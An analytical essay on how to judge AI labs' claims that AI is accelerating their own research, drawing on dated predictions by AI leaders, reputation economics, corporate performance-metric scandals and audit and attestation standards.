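Even a clear acceleration could have come from more computing power, more staff, better data or a one-off advance. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If newer models had a lower loss than older ones at the same compute, better methods or data would have to be responsible. If all the models lay on one curve, the improvement might have come only from training bigger models.

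Data may matter more to AI progress than most accounts of clever research suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were tiny by the leading labs' standards, and those labs may have better data than the public does. A company could speed up its progress by buying or collecting better data, even if its researchers worked no faster. But if AI agents filtered and cleaned the data, some of that gain would count as research acceleration. The possible causes overlap, and no public data series separates them.

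The timing of a jump in AI progress can rule out some explanations for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined the release of Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, it looked like six months of progress in two. Anthropic's researchers had to build Mythos with the help of earlier models, and Todd thinks those models sped them up too little to explain the jump. He considers a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute more plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.

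The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's loss. METR places the bend in February 2026, so OpenAI must have done much of the research behind it in 2025. OpenAI says the median member of its research organization still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Agents therefore probably don't explain why the loss began to fall, though a few heavy users could have made an important contribution earlier, and agents may have helped keep the loss falling since.

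Public results also lag behind what the labs have internally. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than any released model, but METR left the internal model out of its fit. Anthropic has restricted how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier AI, so outside researchers may have weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff. So the lack of acceleration in the public optimization records is only weak evidence about the pace of research inside Anthropic.

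## Dated predictions and the discipline of reputation

Nobody can check today whether AI has doubled the speed of a lab's research, but listeners can check a dated prediction by the lab's leader once the date passes. Suppose a leader says that research is going twice as fast and that the next model will therefore finish week-long tasks by June. If it can't, listeners have a reason to doubt the doubling and to trust the leader's other claims less. The prediction could also come true without faster research, because of extra computing power. But over several predictions, listeners can learn how often the leader is right.

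### How much one prediction can show

Suppose an investor thinks a leader is equally likely to be careful or promotional. Careful leaders' predictions come true 80% of the time and promotional leaders' 40% of the time. Out of 50 leaders of each kind, 40 careful ones and 20 promotional ones will be right. After a correct prediction, the chance that the leader is careful is therefore 40/60, or 67%. The other 10 careful leaders and 30 promotional ones will be wrong, so after a wrong prediction the chance is 10/40, or 25%.

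Each hit doubles the odds that the leader is careful, and each miss divides them by three. A hit followed by a miss leaves a 40% chance that the leader is careful, and it takes five hits in a row to raise that chance above 95%. The investor's trust in the leader's next claim changes less. She starts out giving it a 60% chance of being true, which rises to 67% after a hit and falls to 50% after a miss.

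These figures assume that someone other than the leader decides what counts as a hit. If promotional leaders grade themselves and report half of their misses as hits, they will report success 70% of the time, against 80% for careful leaders who grade honestly. A reported success then raises the chance that the leader is careful from 50% to only 53%.

### Building trust and spending it

Reputation gives even a dishonest speaker a reason to tell the truth, at least for a while. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. The speaker builds credibility by giving accurate information, but may later benefit from using that credibility to deceive the listener.

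Suppose being believed is worth $1 million a year to a dishonest leader for the next ten years, and one exposed lie would end that income. A lie that brings in $3 million isn't worth risking the $10 million total, but one that brings in $50 million just before a share sale is. Until the sale, the leader's record looks the same as an honest person's. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the stakes are much larger than they were while the speaker was building it.

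In that example, listeners can recognize a lie once they see the outcome. *Using privileged information to manipulate markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to speakers whose private information is unreliable. Honest speakers then make mistakes too, so a wrong prediction never proves dishonesty, and an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that protecting market prices may require limits on trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify, since such limits would reduce what insiders gain by misleading people.

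### Wanting to look well informed

A speaker may also slant a forecast without caring what listeners do with it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who only wants people to think that her information is good. In general, she does not report it honestly, even though people will compare her forecast with what happens.

Their simplest case has two possible outcomes. Suppose the expert's private information points to the right one 70% of the time on average, and everyone already thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will write most code within a year. Her information suggests that it won't, but combining it with the shared estimate still gives a 63% chance that it will. If listeners take her forecast at face value, she does best by predicting that AI will write most code, which hides her private information. With these numbers, she would report that information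 honestly only if everyone's initial estimate were between 30% and 70%.

Experts who know how good they are can instead be tempted to exaggerate. Better-informed people tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so an expert who overstates hers can look better informed if listeners expect her to report them honestly.

Competition for attention can also reward extreme forecasts. Suppose nine forecasters predict that AI will automate research in 2030. A tenth forecaster thinks 2030 has a 30% chance of being right and 2027 a 10% chance. Saying 2030 would give her a 30% chance of one-tenth of the credit, while saying 2027 would give her a 10% chance of all of it. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) finds that forecasts in winner-take-all contests are too far apart for this reason. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, a handbook chapter, notes that the most accurate forecaster gets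 a disproportionate share of public attention.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the reputational theory by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. Unlike the experts in that theory, AI leaders have a direct interest in what listeners believe, so they may have several reasons to shade a forecast.

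### Evidence from earnings forecasts

Managers often forecast their company's earnings, and the actual figures come out within months, so researchers can compare many forecasts with results. Hutton and Stocken found in *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts* (2009) that share prices respond more to a new forecast when the company has a record of accurate ones.

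Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that the bias in managers' forecasts followed their incentives more closely when investors would have found it harder to detect. Earnings forecasts are well suited to discipline by reputation, because they recur often and accounting rules define the quantity being forecast. Forecasts about automated research have neither advantage, so one would expect incentives to bias them more.

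### What AI leaders predicted

AI leaders have made several predictions with dates, but they usually left other terms open.

| Prediction | Due | What was fixed beforehand | Who judges | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Dates and percentage | Anyone, though Anthropic's logs are private | Missed for code in general, and probably at Anthropic |
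| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Date | Nobody named | Impossible to score |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated research intern | September 2026 | Date | OpenAI | OpenAI declared it met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Date | Nobody else named | Pending |
| Amodei, February 2026: AI can do end-to-end coding | 2027 or 2028 | A range of dates | Nobody named | Pending |
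| Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, June 2026: Claude's code is better than human code | "Within the year" | Little | Probably Anthropic staff | Pending |

On March 10, 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said he thought "we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant, or whether to count every line an AI produced or only the lines that programmers kept.

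In context he seems to have meant code in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong. Shortly after the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys may be inaccurate, but the true share of production code would have had to be several times higher than Claude's estimate for the prediction to hold for such code.

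Greenblatt scored the prediction more generously in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, by applying it to Anthropic alone, but he still judged it probably false. He believed, based partly on private conversations with employees, that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on some teams but more like 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that people ran once and threw away.

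Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that within Anthropic the prediction was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true "on many teams", not uniformly. Journalists reported the stronger statement. Greenblatt objected more to Amodei's failure to admit the miss clearly than to the miss itself. He read the forecast as giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and an honest forecaster who says 65% will be wrong about a third of the time.

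The company's statements remained inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while a spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%. A month later, in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, though it was about eleven months old. Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, by Anthropic's conservative count.

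The second half of the prediction was that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all code. This could not be proved wrong, because "may" allows for any outcome. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the whole forecast three days after the twelve months ended. Its author had expected to laugh at it, but he thought AI might well be writing 90% of all new code by then. He had no count to support this, and he found the forecast too simple because much of the AI's code was for software that nobody would otherwise have written.

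Amodei was therefore right about the direction but too early, since the change took perhaps two or three times as long as he predicted at his own company. That is a respectable record for a forecast many people thought absurd. But he also told Patel that AI writing 90% of lines is "a very weak criterion", far from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing features and writing memos. Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have been little evidence of how much faster Anthropic's research was going.

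OpenAI announced in an October 2025 livestream that it aimed to build an AI research intern. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. He wrote separately that it would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (AI chips) and that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach the goal. The Decoder described the planned intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research.

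On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Its definition of the goal includes neither the number of chips nor any acceleration. It covers well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably qualify. OpenAI published a lot of data on how its staff use agents, but no threshold to compare it with.

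Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. The grade may still be right, since OpenAI named a date eleven months ahead, admitted that it might miss it, and had much more capable agents when the date came. But an outsider who doubted that the system counted as an intern would have no agreed test to apply. In terms of the earlier example, this is a reported success, so it should change a reader's opinion of OpenAI's forecasting only a little.

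OpenAI deliberately left the terms of its 2028 goal open. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said the aim was to "have a true automated AI researcher and define what that means" rather than argue over definitions of artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI's description of its goal may already be shifting. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was aiming for a researcher "that can work under human supervision". Supervision makes sense for safety, and a system could run its own projects while people oversee it. But if the 2028 researcher needs frequent correction, OpenAI could call it a success under the newer wording and would struggle to do so under the older one.

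**Other pending forecasts.** In his interview with Patel, Amodei predicted that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding "in one or two years". He gave examples of engineers' tasks but no test for when AI could do them all. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, forecasts that Claude's code will be "strictly better" than human code within the year. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that staff don't fully agree even on whether the two are equal now, so staff may not agree on when the forecast comes true.

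Favaro and Clark also write that if current trends hold, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. This is easier to score, because METR's time horizons measure it. The trend starts from 12-hour tasks in early 2026 and doubles every four months, which gives 96 hours a year later, or more than two working weeks. But METR is running short of tasks long enough to test this, and the word "could" lets the company deny it was wrong if the systems fall short.

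### Why misses may cost little

Few of these predictions have reached their dates, and it would take many to establish a reputation. If a leader made one clear prediction a year, the investor in the earlier example would need to see five years of correct predictions in a row to be 95% sure that the leader was careful. AI companies change so quickly that a record from five years ago might be a poor guide to the present.

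Investors and employees may also have to act before the predicted date arrives. Amodei's forecast about end-to-end coding runs to early 2028. If Anthropic sells its shares before then, buyers will pay a price that partly reflects the forecast, and the company will keep the money whether or not the forecast comes true. Sobel's speaker would be most tempted to sacrifice a good reputation in this situation.

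Leaders can also affect whether their predictions come true. A company that wants AI to write 90% of its code can tell its engineers to use AI for everything, and Greenblatt thinks staff who use AI heavily to learn about it may already be raising the share without a matching gain in productivity. OpenAI can decide how many chips and people to devote to its intern. It is reasonable for a company to pursue its goals this way, but doing so makes success weaker evidence of good forecasting.

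There is little sign that anyone punishes a developer whose prediction fails. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, the year his prediction failed. Customers can try Claude, so they have no reason to stop paying for it because Amodei was wrong about a percentage. Investors might care more, but a forecast that was a year too early may still have led them to a good investment.

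### Forecasts that were too cautious

Defenders of the leaders can reply that people have also underestimated AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people inside the labs had been warning of fast progress for some time and that outsiders should have believed them. METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic but found progress at roughly twice the earlier pace. Greenblatt, who had caught Amodei's error, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its short timelines.

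This is a good reason not to treat every bold prediction as hype. It is less clear that the leaders were too cautious, since most of these examples concern outsiders. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is probably the best example from a company. It came eight days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though the company's lawyers may have chosen the cautious wording.

The comparison with METR also has limits. METR's estimate concerns how fast capabilities improve, and Greenblatt may have had a different quantity in mind. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence that readers have to take the result that supposedly vindicates the insiders partly on trust.

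### Making a prediction that others can score

Amodei could have made his prediction much easier to score with a few more words. For example, he could have given a 65% chance that by September 10, 2025, Claude would have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in the previous month. He would also have had to explain how to treat lines that a person had edited or another tool had generated, and who would do the counting. In general, a scorable prediction needs:

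- an event that two people with the same data would classify in the same way;
- a stated scope, such as one company or all professional programmers;
- a deadline;
- a probability;
- a data source that will still exist at the deadline, and someone other than the speaker to judge it;
- a public record of the original wording, with any later changes marked.

The probability replaces words like "may" and "plausible", and it makes a single miss easier to interpret. A common way to score it is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A leader who believes the chance is 65% can expect a score of about 0.23 by saying so and 0.29 by claiming 90%. A leader who cares about the score therefore does best by stating the probability they believe, though one who cares more about headlines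 may still prefer 90%.

The subject of the prediction also matters. Greenblatt asks for forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead about things more meaningful than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI will do on its own and, as far as anyone can measure it, how much AI will speed up Anthropic's engineers. Short deadlines would also produce a track record sooner.

Greenblatt worries that criticism like his will discourage leaders from making specific predictions, and he promises to praise those who make them. The earlier example suggests that careful leaders have something to gain even without praise. If the investor starts out 50% confident that a leader is careful, one scorable prediction will on average move her to 58% if the leader is careful and 42% if the leader is promotional. Careful leaders should therefore be more willing than promotional ones to make such predictions, and an investor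 has some reason to be suspicious of a leader who makes only vague ones. That suspicion should be mild, because a careful leader may also have a lawyer who advises against naming a number.

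## Unaudited performance indicators in finance

AI leaders have made too few dated predictions to be judged on them, but investors have long dealt with *key performance indicators*. These are operating figures, such as daily users or sales per store, that a company defines, counts and publishes itself, outside its audited accounts. Some have been badly wrong, and speedup figures, which AI developers also produce themselves, could be wrong in the same ways.

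### Where the figure sits

The annual report of a US listed company includes financial statements, which an outside auditor checks, and a discussion in which managers explain the results. Performance indicators usually appear in the discussion. The auditor has to read it and consider whether anything in it materially conflicts with the financial statements. But the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, part of the US auditing standards, states that the auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate other ...". The PCAOB dates the basic paragraph to 1975.

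Suppose an online shop reports revenue of $500 million and 50 million customers. The auditor tests the revenue against invoices and bank records, and would notice if managers wrote $600 million in their discussion of the results. But if the shop really had 40 million customers, the auditor could read the whole report without noticing the error, because the financial statements don't include the number of customers.

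A speedup figure resembles the number of customers, but with fewer safeguards.

| | Daily users or same-store sales | A developer's speedup figure |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | The unaudited part of a filing, and press releases | Mostly essays, safety reports and interviews |
| Who defines and counts it | The company | The company |
| Who checks it | An auditor, but only for conflicts with the accounts | Nobody, unless the developer invites someone in |
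| Who answers for it | Executives who certify the filing | Often nobody by name |
| What it eventually has to fit | Revenue | Nothing in the accounts |

Anthropic's statement that it has met its acceleration threshold is an exception, because it appears in a prospectus, where the company is liable even for innocent mistakes.

### Two mistakes in counting

In March 2019, Twitter began letting people link several accounts and switch between them easily. When someone used their main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active too, so it overstated its daily users for twelve quarters. Twitter's lawyers explained in *Correspondence with SEC* (2022) that the company's data scientists had found the error in March 2022 while looking into possible new features.

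Twitter overstated its user count by 1.4 to 1.9 million, or just below 1%, in the quarters it corrected, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter admits overstating audience figures for three years*. It could not recalculate figures from before the last quarter of 2020 because it had not kept the data. Twitter had already admitted in 2017 to overcounting its monthly users by one to two million, according to Nairametrics' *Twitter says it inflated user numbers by 1.9 million for 3 years* (2022).

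Twitter told the SEC that the error was immaterial, because it changed neither the trend nor the financial statements, and that its controls were therefore effective. The error was small, but the controls had missed it for three years, and Twitter found it by luck. AI developers have newer measurement systems than Twitter had and change their tools more often, so similar mistakes seem likely. A developer that compares its current output with its 2024 output can correct the baseline only if it has kept its 2024 logs.

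Facebook made a larger mistake, with a simpler cause, in the average video viewing time it reported to advertisers. It told them that it divided the total time people spent watching a video by the number of people who played it. In Millman's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*, the company explains that it had instead divided by the number who watched for at least three seconds.

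Suppose 100 people start a video. Forty leave after one second and sixty watch for twenty seconds, for a total of 1,240 seconds. The true average is 12.4 seconds, but Facebook's method, which divides the total by only the sixty who stayed, gives 20.7, which is 67% too high. The percentage error depends only on the share of people who leave early. *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Facebook told an ad-buying agency it had overstated viewing times by 60% to 80%, which implies that roughly 38% to 44% of people were leaving within three seconds.

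Leaving people out of a denominator isn't wrong in itself. OpenAI also does this when it counts experiments per active experimenter, but it discloses the exclusion by putting "active" in the metric's name. Facebook published one definition and used another, and no reader could have detected the mismatch from the published numbers.

Advertisers sued, alleging that Facebook's numbers were actually inflated by 150% to 900%. Facebook called the suit meritless but agreed to pay $40 million to settle it (Fortune, 2019). It had also agreed to give an industry body, the Media Rating Council, detailed data for an audit, including how many milliseconds each ad was on screen (Fortune, 2017). Advertisers could press for this because they were spending money based on Facebook's numbers. AI developers' customers pay for the models regardless of how fast the research behind them was, so they have less reason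 to insist on an audit of research speed.

### A target that staff learned to hit

For years, Wells Fargo published the average number of products per household at its retail bank. It presented this "cross-sell metric" as proof that it was good at selling existing customers more of what they needed. Growth in the metric affected some executives' pay, and branch employees had sales goals that many could not meet honestly.

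In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, Wells Fargo admitted that employees opened accounts without customers' permission, created PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had asked for, and moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look funded. They also talked people into accounts they would never use. People at the bank called this "gaming", and the bank fired more than 5,300 employees for it between 2011 and 2016. One manager wrote that the head of the retail bank was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

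In 2015, Wells Fargo reported 6.13 products per household, a metric it had described to investors as a count of products "used". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020), an order against the bank's former chief executive, the bank's staff later calculated that the figure would have been 5.17 if it had included only products that customers actively used. The reported figure was almost a fifth higher than that.

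In 2013 Wells Fargo also began counting money-transfer accounts in the metric without telling investors. The metric rose by 0.11 that year, and the bank told investors it had achieved a record. Of that rise, 0.04 came from the added product and the rest from accounts idle for at least a year.

In 2016 the bank considered publishing the lower, "active" figure but decided against it, partly because executives feared questions about past sales. Instead it began counting only households with a checking account, which raised the figure for February 2016 from 6.09 to 6.28. This time the bank disclosed the change and recalculated earlier years on the same basis, but the figures still included the unwanted accounts.

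An auditor who only counted accounts would have confirmed Wells Fargo's figure of 6.13, because most of the accounts existed. To find the problem, she would have had to ask whether customers wanted them. Counting merged code raises the same difficulty. A developer could publish a measure like the alternative that Wells Fargo did not use, such as the share of merged code still running after six months.

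Nobody has accused an AI developer of conduct like Wells Fargo's, but padding code is easier than forging a customer's signature and is usually legal.

The SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) announced a penalty that was part of a $3 billion settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice. The SEC found that the former chief executive, John Stumpf, had unreasonably relied on colleagues' assurances when he certified the bank's reports. He paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. In 2023 the former head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, agreed to pay $3 million (SEC, 2023).

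### A flattering definition

When Groupon, which sold discount coupons, filed to sell shares to the public in June 2011, it highlighted a measure called "adjusted consolidated segment operating income". The measure involved no miscounting, but it left out the cost of marketing to new subscribers. Groupon earned $60.6 million in 2010 by this measure but had an operating loss of $420 million by standard accounting, as CNNMoney (2011) reported.

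Groupon's chief executive, Andrew Mason, argued that the excluded costs were an investment that would end once the company's growth slowed. SEC staff called the exclusion "potentially misleading" and told Groupon to remove the measure. In Groupon's *Correspondence with SEC* (2011), the company agreed to do so, though Mason still mentioned in a letter in the same filing that Groupon tracked the measure internally.

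Strictly speaking, this was an adjusted financial measure, which the SEC regulates more strictly than operating figures. It was also easier to correct, because Groupon's accounts included the marketing costs and a reader could subtract them to get the loss. If an AI developer reports how much faster its engineers write code but leaves out the extra time they spend reviewing it, a reader has no accounts from which to make a similar correction.

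The staff also questioned an ordinary operating figure, Groupon's number of subscribers. They had the company state that it counted everyone who had registered and not unsubscribed, including people who had never bought anything. By the end of June, Groupon had 116 million subscribers, of whom 23 million had made a purchase.

### Do investors learn anything from such figures?

Despite cases like these, unaudited indicators seem informative on the whole. *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings* (Givoly, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied 28 of them at 659 airlines, oil and gas companies, drug makers and retailers. For each announcement, it compared the company's figure with analysts' forecasts and then looked at the share price over three days.

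The study combined the three most closely followed indicators in each industry and sorted the surprises into thirds. Shares with the best surprises did 2.7 percentage points better than those with the worst, after allowing for news about earnings and revenue in the same announcements. The equivalent gap was 5.4 points for earnings and 2.2 for revenue, so investors reacted to the unaudited indicators about as strongly as to revenue. The effect was clear in every industry except drug making. However, analysts had chosen to forecast these indicators, which were therefore probably more useful than the average one.

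Givoly and colleagues then read more than 1,300 annual reports to see how retailers calculated one indicator, the growth of sales at existing stores. Retailers count only stores that have been open for some minimum time, so that new openings don't inflate the growth rate. The most common minimum was 12 months, but some companies used 24.

In the 14% of cases where the retailer did not explain its calculation, the gap in share prices between good and bad surprises was only about 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 when it did. Retailers that explain their calculations may differ in other ways, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that investors give much less weight to a number when they don't know how it was calculated.

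About 9% of the retailers' figures came from a year in which the company changed its definition. Share prices reacted to these figures as strongly as usual, but analysts almost stopped using them to revise their earnings forecasts. Perhaps analysts noticed the new definition and many investors did not. If so, a company could gain from changing a definition, at least for a while. Givoly and colleagues mention two web-hosting and email-marketing companies that the SEC pursued in 2018 for inflating subscriber growth by redefining a "paying subscriber".

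Companies can also stop promoting a figure. Until mid-2014, Wells Fargo included its cross-sell metric in earnings releases and calls, usually to emphasize its growth. The metric stopped growing in the second quarter of that year and fell in the third. The bank still reported it in its quarterly filings, but investors would have been right to take its absence from the press releases as bad news. Millman reports that when Facebook replaced its faulty metric with "Average Watch Time", the advertising company Publicis complained that this was a new name for what the old metric should have measured. A new name makes it harder to compare the corrected figures with the old ones.

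An AI developer may have better reasons to drop a figure, such as those Google gave for moving away from reporting AI's share of code and those Anthropic gave for publishing less about staff productivity. Readers can't rule out that the numbers had also become less flattering, but they could judge this better if each company published the old measure alongside its replacement for a year.

### What the SEC asks for

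The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, has called performance indicators the "forgotten middle" of company reporting, because regulators focused more on adjusted financial measures and environmental data. In 2016 the SEC asked whether it should require standard indicators for each industry. Most respondents, including the four largest accounting firms, did not want it to prescribe specific indicators.

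The SEC instead left the choice to companies and explained how they should present whatever they chose. Its guidance, in the Federal Register's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), covers figures as varied as daily users, staff turnover and the number of data breaches. The SEC generally expects a company to:

- define the figure clearly and explain how it calculates it;
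- say why the figure is useful to investors and how managers use it;
- consider whether readers need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind it;
- disclose material changes in method, with the reasons and the effects, and consider recalculating earlier figures;
- keep effective controls over important figures, so that they are accurate and consistent.

None of this requires an audit. The guidance mostly explains the implications of older rules, which bar companies from misleading investors and require them to have procedures for handling the information they disclose.

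To meet these expectations, Anthropic would have to settle on one baseline and one denominator for its eightfold rise in merged code, and explain why the figure is useful to investors.

The guidance applies to the discussion in a company's filings, and Anthropic published the eightfold figure in an essay. But Givoly and colleagues note that the SEC may ask a company to include in its filings the indicators it uses elsewhere, such as on its website.

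### Research speed has no ledger

Rules like these make it easier to compare a company's figures from one quarter to the next, but they help less with comparisons between companies. The retailers' definitions differ, and Twitter warned that its user count followed no industry standard.

Investors in ordinary companies can also eventually check operating figures against the audited accounts. Suppose a retailer had sales of $1 billion last year, has opened and closed no stores, and reports 10% growth at existing stores. Its revenue should now be about $1.1 billion. If the auditor confirms only $1.02 billion, something is wrong with the growth figure. A social network's revenue is less closely tied to its number of users, but if its reported users doubled every year and its advertising revenue never grew, investors would start to doubt the user figures.

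This check is slow and catches only large errors. Nobody could have detected Twitter's 1% overstatement from its revenue. Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts brought in millions of dollars in fees. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the misconduct three years before the bank settled with regulators.

Claims of research acceleration lack even this check. A developer's accounts show what it spends on staff and computing power, which are inputs to research. They also show revenue, but that depends on prices, competitors and chip supply as well as model quality. Anthropic's revenue could grow tenfold without its research speeding up, or its research could speed up a year before customers saw a better model.

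A developer could therefore follow all of the SEC's guidance and report merged code per engineer by the same definition every quarter for ten years. Investors would have a reliable record of how much code its engineers merged and when the pace changed. They would still need a calculation like Kwa's, with all its assumptions, to estimate how much faster the research was going.

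## Third-party attestation of research productivity figures

A developer's financial accounts can't confirm a speedup figure, so if it wants outsiders to believe the figure, it has to let somebody examine the evidence. In an *attestation*, an independent party reports on whether a stated figure meets stated criteria. Accountants already do this for many things besides financial accounts. IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* (2013) mentions internal controls and sustainability reports as uses of ISAE 3000, the main international standard for this work, which is published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

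### From a claim to a conclusion

Before an accounting firm could attest to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, Anthropic would have to state a claim precise enough to test, such as "the median engineer merged 8.0 times as many lines per working day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024".

The claim needs criteria, or rules for measuring it, that settle which codebase to measure, who counts as an engineer and how to treat lines that a formatting tool produced. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. Criteria are reliable if different people who apply them to the same evidence get reasonably similar answers.

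The examiner then picks log entries at random and looks for the matching code, in case the log contains merges that never happened. She also picks pieces of code and looks for the matching entries, because entries missing from 2024 would make the rise look too large. If Anthropic refused to show her the 2024 logs, she would have to qualify her conclusion or decline to give one.

Finally, she reports whether the figure is right "in all material respects". If she had decided that errors below 5% didn't matter and her own count gave 7.8, she could still approve the 8.0.

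An examiner can also measure something herself instead of checking the company's measurement. TaxGuru, an Indian tax and accounting site, calls this direct reporting and explains that India's version of the standard covers only attestation. METR has done something like both attestation and direct reporting at Anthropic. In its May review of a safety report, METR (2026) judged whether the evidence supported the company's stated conclusion. In its November assessment of acceleration, METR made its own estimate.

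### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed procedures

To give *reasonable assurance*, the examiner does enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as that the eightfold figure follows the criteria. To give *limited assurance*, she does less, often relying on questions and comparisons, and concludes only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the figure is wrong. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* sets out the two wordings. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with an audit of financial statements and limited assurance with a review of them.

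The standards attach no percentages to these levels, but a hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one in five published figures is materially wrong, and neither examination rejects a correct figure. If the fuller examination catches 95% of the wrong figures and the lighter one catches 60%, about 1% of the figures that pass the fuller examination are wrong, compared with about 9% of those that pass the lighter one.

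In a third kind of engagement, *agreed-upon procedures*, the examiner runs tests that she and the client chose together and reports the results without an overall conclusion. She might write that she recalculated the ratio and got 8.0, and that 197 of 200 sampled entries matched the code. Readers have to decide for themselves what the three mismatches mean. The IAASB has a separate standard for this work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has standards for all three kinds of engagement, which it calls examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures.

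### What a speedup figure could get today

An auditor could probably give reasonable assurance on counts taken from logs, if the company publishes its definitions and has kept the old records. The eightfold rise in code and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays are both such counts. Success rates graded by an AI classifier would be harder to verify, because checking them takes qualified human graders.

A staff survey suits an agreed-upon procedures engagement. An examiner could confirm that 130 people answered Anthropic's March poll, that the median productivity multiplier they reported was about four, and that the company left nobody out. The examiner could even give reasonable assurance that the company had calculated the median correctly. But a reader might take this as assurance that staff really were four times as productive, which the examiner could not know.

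An auditor could give neither level of assurance on an overall research speedup, because there are no reliable criteria for how fast a lab would have gone without AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the broader complaint that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of auditing is therefore premature. Her subject is the risk of losing control of AI, but the objection also applies to research speed.

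Accountants partly get around this problem when they examine forecasts. An examiner can't vouch that a forecast will come true, but under the IAASB's standard on prospective information, she considers whether the assumptions give a reasonable basis for it and whether the company calculated it correctly from them. She could treat a calculation like Kwa's the same way, by confirming the code count, checking that an uplift of 2.83 follows if coding took up half of researchers' time, and giving limited assurance on that assumption. However, readers might well remember only that an accountant had approved 2.83.

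### METR's estimate for Anthropic

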